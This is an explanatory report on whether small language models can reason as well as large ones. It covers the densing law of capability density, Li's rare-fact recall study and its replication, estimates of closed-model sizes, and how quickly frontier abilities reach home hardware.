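Karpathy told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that pre-training does two unrelated things. It gives a model knowledge, and it builds the circuits that let the model solve problems. He thinks the knowledge may hold models back, because they rely on it when a task differs from what is common on the web. For example, when he wrote his own routine for coordinating eight graphics chips, coding models kept trying to put the standard one back.

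Karpathy also attributes the size of large models to poor training text. He says a random page from a pre-training collection is mostly rubbish, and large models use most of their parameters to memorise such text. His solution is to have capable models refine the text, then distil a small model from a much better model. He guesses that in 20 years a model with a billion parameters could hold a productive conversation and identify when it needed to look something up. He would still train it on basic knowledge, since a model that had to look up everything could not think.

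In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, the software blogger Goedecke doubts that reasoning can be neatly separated from knowledge, though he likes the idea of a model that could run on a phone all day at almost no cost. People learn a technique from concrete cases and can apply it generally only after using it many times. If a model's reasoning depends on such cases in the same way, removing them would remove the technique too.

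Reasoning itself might also need many parameters. Goedecke cites research at Anthropic in which a small model represented a dog only as a dog, while a larger one also represented it as an animal and a pet. If good reasoning depends on broad concepts like these, a small core may be too small to hold them. He adds that even a good small core might find few users, because people tend to want the best model available, which may always be a large one.

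### Experiments on separating facts from reasoning

One way to test the idea is to delete a model's memorised material and see what it can still do. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They measured how sharply the model's prediction error, averaged over many texts, rises as the parameters move in a given direction. Directions that many texts depend on have a large effect on this average, while those that serve a single memorised passage have hardly any. They kept the directions with large effects and deleted the others.

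The edited model recited much less of its training text. It also got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, but it could still reason logically and answer questions from a supplied text. It improved on some reasoning tests. This supports Karpathy's division, except that arithmetic got worse along with factual recall. Merullo and colleagues think arithmetic relies on narrow, specialised parts of the model, much as factual recall does. A core could use a calculator for arithmetic.

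The experiment does not settle Goedecke's first objection, because the model learned to reason before the deletion, when it still had the facts. It may have needed them to learn to reason, even if it did not need them afterwards. The deletion also did not produce a smaller model that could do the same work.

In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) tried to keep many facts out of the model's weights from the start of training. They marked facts such as birth dates in Wikipedia's text and put 54.6 million of them in a database. The model learned to write a database query wherever such a fact came up. The training loss excluded the fact itself, so the model was not trained to memorise it.

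The models then wrote biographies, which were scored by the share of statements that a trusted source supported. A 382-million-parameter model trained this way scored 31.9%, compared with 14.0% for the same model with ordinary training and 34.0% for Llama 2 7B. It also did as well as the ordinarily trained model on five tests of language understanding. A model can therefore learn to use language without memorising such details. But models this small can't do much difficult reasoning, so it is still unknown whether a model can also learn to reason without memorising them.

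Another objection is that a model must already know something to search well. Someone who has never heard of a disease can search for its symptoms but not for its name. The results of Liu and colleagues are consistent with this. Their small model nearly caught up with the larger one on HotpotQA, but not on the harder research questions, and it did far better with evidence that a more knowledgeable model had found. But the small model was also worse at reasoning, which would explain the same results.

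Namazu Small shows that a model can search well without knowing obscure facts. It answered only 6.8% of the questions on SimpleQA Verified from memory, yet on BrowseComp it beat a model with far better recall. It also scored 92.0 on JMLE, a test based on Japan's medical licensing examination, so it has plenty of ordinary professional knowledge to help it write queries and judge the results. That fits Karpathy's view that a core needs basic knowledge, but Namazu has 30 billion parameters, 30 times his guess for the size of a core.

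## Whether the size needed for a given ability falls over time

The model size needed for a given score on tests of mathematics, programming, reasoning and academic knowledge is falling. If it kept falling at the rate found in the best-known measurement, a model with 1 billion parameters would match today's 30-billion-parameter models on such tests in about 17 months. That is much sooner than Karpathy's guess of about 20 years for a cognitive core of a billion parameters. On rare facts, though, new models of a given size do hardly any better than old ones.

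### Capability density

Researchers at Tsinghua University and ModelBest, the company behind MiniCPM5, named this trend the densing law. They compare each model with a series of reference models that they trained to a single recipe. A model's capability density is

ρ = N_ref(S)/N,

where N is the model's number of parameters, S is its score on a set of tests, and N_ref(S) is the number of parameters a reference model would need for the same score. If a model with 4 billion parameters scores as well as a reference model with 12 billion, its density is 3.

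Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, calculated N_ref in two steps. They first trained reference models of six sizes, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, and measured their loss on worked answers to the test questions. This gave a formula, similar to the one from Hoffmann and colleagues, for predicting loss from the number of parameters and the amount of training text. The reference models were too small to answer most of the questions, so the team then used larger MiniCPM models to fit an S-shaped curve that converts loss into a test score. To find a new model's density, they worked backwards from its score to a loss, and from that loss to N_ref, the size a reference model would need if trained on 1 trillion tokens.

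They applied this to 29 open models on five tests: MMLU, BBH, two sets of short programming tasks and a set of mathematics problems. Llama 1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while Gemma 2 9B and MiniCPM3-4B, from 2024, reached about 3. The team then fitted a line to the highest density at each date:

ln ρ_max = At + B,

where t is the number of days since Llama 1 came out. A was about 0.0073, which means that the maximum density doubled every ln 2/0.0073 = 95 days. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version in November 2025. It covers 51 models and gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months between February 2023 and April 2025, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

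When density doubles, the size needed for a given score halves. If a score takes N₀ parameters today, then m months later it takes

N₀ × 2^(−m/3.5).

After 12 months, the divisor is 2^(12/3.5) = 10.8, so a score that needed 70 billion parameters would need about 6.5 billion.

Some later models have kept up this pace. In data from the research group Epoch AI, LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74.0% on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025. By June 2026, Qwen3.5-4B, which is an eighth of the size, had scored 76.2%. The size needed for a score of at least 74.0% therefore halved at least once every 3.7 months on average, over at most 11 months. However, this compares only one pair of models, and their scores may come from different test settings.

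### Why density has risen

Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the increase to more and better training text. Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, while the reference size always assumes 1 trillion. Under the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same loss as a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion, so its density would be about 4 without any improvement in method. The formula probably overstates the benefit of so much text, but part of the trend must still come from developers using more computation to train small models. That part will slow down when useful text runs short or the benefit of longer training no longer justifies the computation.

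Shrinking an existing model did not usually raise its density. Xiao and colleagues compared several small models with the larger ones that Meta, Google and Nvidia had pruned or distilled to make them. Only Gemma 2 9B was denser than its original. The team suspects the others were not trained for long enough after being shrunk.

The exact doubling time is less certain than the direction of the trend. The largest reference model has 800 million parameters, so estimating the density of a 70-billion-parameter model requires a long extrapolation. Some developers also inflate their scores by mixing questions similar to the benchmark's into pre-training text. The doubling time has also changed, falling on MMLU alone from about 144 days before the release of ChatGPT to 95 days afterwards.

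The law also leaves out instruction tuning and extended thinking, because Xiao and colleagues tested only models that had no training beyond pre-training. Since thinking lets a small model make up for its size with more computation, they propose basing a future version of the law on computation per answer, which would be more useful for forecasting costs.

Prices have fallen even faster than model size, partly because the software for running models has improved. In December 2022, OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5. By August 2024, Google charged $0.075 for a model that performed better, a 267-fold drop.

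### Rare facts and release dates

To find out whether the same trend applies to facts, Li wrote 1,400 questions that a model can't work out by reasoning. He sorted them into seven tiers of 200 using six "landmark" models, from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Gemini 3.1 Pro. For example, a question belongs to the third tier if Qwen3-32B answered it correctly and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did not. None of the six could answer the questions in the last tier.

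An easy question asks for the capital of Norway. One of the hardest asks what body of water the Bolshaya Khopa, in Russia's Arkhangelsk region, flows into (the Soyana). Many of the hard questions name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author.

Across 93 open-weight models, the line that best fits the results is

accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 log10 N,

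where N is the total number of parameters in billions. It predicts 32% for a model with 3 billion parameters, 48% for one with 30 billion and 64% for one with 300 billion. Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models, total size explained 67% of the variation in accuracy and active size 41%.

Li then added each model's release date to the formula to see whether newer models know more at the same size. Doubling a model's size adds about 4.5 percentage points to its score. If the densing law held for these questions and density doubled every 3.5 months, newer models should gain those 4.5 points every 3.5 months at the same size, or 1.29 points a month. The measured gain, across models released over 31 months, was 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

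Li ran the same analysis on scores that developers had published for four other tests.

| Test | Models | Variation explained by size | Gain per month at the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 30 | 52% | 1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 69% | 0.82 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 71% | 0.58 points |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 90% | 0.03 points |
| Li's questions | 93 | 91% | 0.09 points |

The more a test rewards reasoning, the faster scores have risen at a given size. (The monthly gain in the last row differs slightly from the one in the main analysis, but both are close to zero.) Li dropped about 15% of his candidate questions because a smaller landmark model got them right and a larger one got them wrong. This filter could make size look more important than it is. SimpleQA is a useful check because other researchers wrote it and it had no such filter. It shows the same flat trend, though with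 only ten models.

### What the replication found

In *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, Benjamin and Lawrence (2026) reran the analysis in the first version of Li's paper, which gave a time trend of −0.0010 a month. They allowed for differences between developers and between model families, removed the thinking versions of models, removed the open-weight landmark models and changed the scoring. The trend stayed within 0.004 of zero each time, well below the +0.0117 that the densing law implied for that version.

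Benjamin and Lawrence found more fault with other parts of the study. They flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions, or 9.4%, as ambiguous or wrong. A quarter of the questions about computer scientists used a name that several published researchers share. Another question asked which country Cape Simpson is in and accepted only Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica each have one too. Benjamin and Lawrence also thought the advantage of total over active size was exaggerated. Most of the mixture-of-experts models had between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and a range that narrow makes any relation look weak. When they compared how well each count predicted a model's size, the active count did only about 13% worse.

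The most serious fault was in the scoring. The first version deducted a point for each wrong answer, so a model that guessed badly could have a negative score on a hard tier. The paper said that these negative scores counted in full, but the code raised them to zero. This helped small models most because they guess more. It raised the average for models with fewer than 1 billion parameters from −0.39 to about 0.05, and for those with more than 500 billion from 0.51 to 0.57.

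The adjustment made the fitted line much flatter, which greatly changes estimates of a model's size from its score. A 15-point lead implies a model about ten times larger with the flatter line, but only about three times larger with the steeper one.

### How large the closed models are

Li's first version estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters, a figure that spread widely online. After correcting the scoring and removing the flawed questions, Benjamin and Lawrence got about 1.5 trillion. They do not think this is the true size either. They think the difference suggests that the method is too sensitive to scoring and question choices to be reliable.

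In the revised paper, Li thanks them, fixes some of the questions and removes the penalty for wrong answers. Without the penalty, scores can't be negative, so it no longer matters whether the code raises negative scores to zero.

| Model | Li, first version | Benjamin and Lawrence | Li, revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 4.7 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 0.54 trillion |
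| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion | – | 2.2 trillion |

The revised estimate for GPT-5.5 has a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters, a factor of ten. Even that range is probably too narrow, because estimates above 1.6 trillion are extrapolations. Very few of the models used to fit the line have more than a trillion parameters, and none has more than 1.6 trillion. Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, would be a good test of whether the line stays straight.

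The new scoring creates a different problem by treating declining to answer as not knowing. Claude Opus 4.7 often declines, while GPT-4.1 almost always guesses. Deducting two points for each wrong answer raises the estimate for Opus from 0.54 to 1.5 trillion parameters and lowers the one for GPT-4.1 from 2.2 to 1.3 trillion, which reverses their order. The problem is even clearer with Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 51.1%, compared with 72.6% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By Li's formula, the newer model would be about 22 times smaller. It much more likely knew many of the answers but would not give them, since it declined 85% of the fifth-tier questions and its predecessor declined 15%.

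The usual alternative is to estimate a model's size from its price and speed. Li puts the uncertainty of this method at a factor of two or more, because outsiders don't know which chips a company uses or how many requests it processes at once. The two methods have different sources of error, so an estimate is more reliable when both produce similar results.

These problems affect the time trend much less, since Li calculated it only from open models whose sizes are known. Refusals could still hide an improvement if newer models know more but decline to answer more often. But the first version scored a refusal higher than a wrong answer, which should have favoured cautious new models, and its trend was flat too.

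### Why both trends can be true

Li presents his result as a refutation of the densing law. Benjamin and Lawrence point out that the law was never meant to cover factual recall, so the result shows only that the law fails on questions like Li's. They have other doubts about the law, including its reliance on tiny reference models and its use of parameters instead of training compute.

Li's explanation, much like the hypothesis behind VibeThinker-3B, is that better training can fit procedures into fewer parameters but can't do the same for arbitrary facts. Suppose a new 3-billion-parameter model solves as many mathematics problems as a 30-billion-parameter model did a year earlier, as the densing law would predict. By Li's formula, it would still score 16 points lower than the larger model on his questions, just as an older 3-billion-parameter model would have.

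The limit on bits per parameter explains why recall can't keep doubling, but it probably doesn't explain why recall has barely risen. Small models also miss facts that they have room to store but that rarely appear in their training text. Developers have greatly increased the amount of training text since 2023, which should have helped. But much of the added text may be mathematics, code and rewritten versions of common material, which would leave the rarest facts about as rare as before. No one has tested this explanation across the models in Li's study.

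If this is right, a developer could raise a small model's recall by choosing its training text differently. Li found that models recognised computer scientists far more often if their names were linked to something widely discussed. Researchers with a very popular software tool or their own Wikipedia page had recognition rates of at least 86%, regardless of how often other papers cited them. Those with neither averaged 34%. Repeating rare facts in many different documents might have a similar effect, up to the limit of what the parameters can hold. The flat trend therefore reflects how developers have trained models so far, and it could rise for a while if their priorities changed.

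### Models that run on a single graphics card

Epoch AI measured how long it takes for the abilities of the best models to reach a home computer. For each date, it calculated the largest model that would fit in the memory of Nvidia's best gaming card at about half a byte per parameter. The limit was 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for its successor, the RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. Epoch AI then fitted one trend to the best open models within the limit and another to the best models of any size, and measured the average delay between them.

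| Measure | Average delay |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | 12.4 months |

The data end in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the delay in everyday use may be longer. The table gives some support for this, since the longest delay is on LM Arena, where users ask two unnamed models their own questions and vote for the better answer. Developers can't prepare a model for this as easily as for a fixed test.

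In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 62% on GPQA-Diamond and 74% on MMLU-Pro in January 2025. Seven months later, Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, with an eighth of the parameters, scored 61% on GPQA-Diamond but only 52% on MMLU-Pro. The required size therefore appears to have halved three times if measured by GPQA-Diamond alone, but the smaller model was still far behind on MMLU-Pro.

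*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, tracks the best open model for a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory. In May 2024 this was Llama 3 70B, which scores 10 on the Artificial Analysis index. By May 2026, Qwen3.6 27B scored 46, only one point less than DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. The Qwen model takes up 15 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter, so it would also fit on a gaming graphics card.

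The article concludes that the intelligence available on a laptop doubled every 10.7 months, but that figure means little because a score of 40 on the index does not represent twice the ability of a score of 20, and Artificial Analysis has changed the scale twice since 2024. The article also does not compare these models with the best closed ones, so it does not show whether the delay of 6 to 12 months has changed. The scores are for models at full precision, and the author estimates that rounding to 4 bits lowers a dense model's score by 1 to 3 points.

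Progress was also uneven. The best score rose from 10 to 16 in the first five months, and Llama 3.3 70B, the article's choice for March 2025, scored only 14. The big gains came later, with mixture-of-experts models that run quickly on a laptop and small models trained to reason.

Factual recall on such hardware should improve much more slowly. By Li's formula, a model with 40 billion parameters answers about 50% of his questions, while GPT-5.5 scored 83%. The newer gaming card raises the size limit from 28 to 40 billion parameters, which adds only 2.5 points. If the time trend stays flat, a home computer without search will catch up on rare facts only as fast as its memory grows.

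### Whether instruction following needs less size than before

No published study has fitted a comparable trend for instruction following. The densing law doesn't cover it, because Xiao and colleagues left out instruction-tuned models. Individual test scores do show that much smaller models can now follow simple instructions. GPT-4 scored 77% on IFEval in 2023, and by 2026 Qwen3.5-4B scored 90%.

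Such pairs don't give a reliable rate. On IFBench, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1 scored 39.6 with 671 billion parameters, and Qwen3.5-4B, which is 168 times smaller, scored 59.2 about a year later. The densing law would predict an 11-fold reduction over that time. But Pyatkin and colleagues had already raised an 8-billion-parameter model to 44.6 in 2025 by training it on the kind of instructions IFBench tests, so even then the task didn't need a model as large as DeepSeek R1. Most of the apparent reduction is a one-time gain from this new kind of training.

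Votes on LM Arena come closer to showing a trend for open-ended requests. In June 2024, Google's Gemma 2 27B was rated 1,286, slightly above the 1,275 of the version of GPT-4 from a year earlier. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure OpenAI has not confirmed. Gemma 3 27B, which is the same size as Gemma 2 27B and came out nine months later, reached 1,363. Under the rating formula, that 77-point lead means users would prefer the newer model's answer about 61% of the time. Up to August 2025, the best models that can run on a gaming graphics card gained 125 points a year and the best models overall gained 80, so small models were catching up. However, votes also depend on tone and correctness, and a user may not notice that an answer broke one of several requirements.

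For the instructions that small models follow worst, there is no evidence yet of a trend. Arize's rerun of the keyword test showed that results had improved greatly in a year, but only in large models. Farajidizaji and Raina tested instructions that go against habit on a single generation of Qwen models. Running their test on Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models of similar sizes would show whether the size at which models start to comply is falling, and would cost little because the models are free to download.

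### What a forecaster can extrapolate

The densing law suggests that, a year from now, models will need several times fewer parameters to reason and program as well as they do today. Forecasts further ahead depend heavily on how long the required number of parameters takes to halve. The table starts from a score that now takes 70 billion parameters to reach.

| Size halves every | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
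|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 6.5 billion | 0.6 billion | 0.06 billion |
| 7 months | 21 billion | 6.5 billion | 2 billion |
| 12 months | 35 billion | 17.5 billion | 8.8 billion |

The last figure in the top row, 60 million parameters, is hard to believe, because a model that small would be a seventh of the size of the Pythia model that could follow simple stories about as well as people. The trend must slow down before models get that small, though nothing in the data shows when. A forecaster should also apply the trend only to the kinds of test it is based on. It describes the best model at each date, so an organisation that picks an average small model will be further behind.

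The law does not predict how fast the largest models will improve. If the largest models keep improving too, small models can reach today's standard within a year and still trail the best models of that year. Epoch AI's delay of 6 to 12 months measures this gap directly, so it is the better guide to how soon a new ability will reach people who run models at home, as long as developers keep releasing strong open models and the ability does not depend on rare facts.

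The safest forecast is that models of a given size will know about as many rare facts in a year or two as they do now. A model with 3 billion parameters would have to score 32 points higher on Li's questions to match one with 300 billion. That would take less than two years at the densing law's rate but about 20 years at the 0.13 points a month that Li measured, and the true rate may be zero. Forecasts of cheap, knowledgeable assistants should therefore be based on better search and larger memory, unless developers find a way to teach small models many more rare facts.
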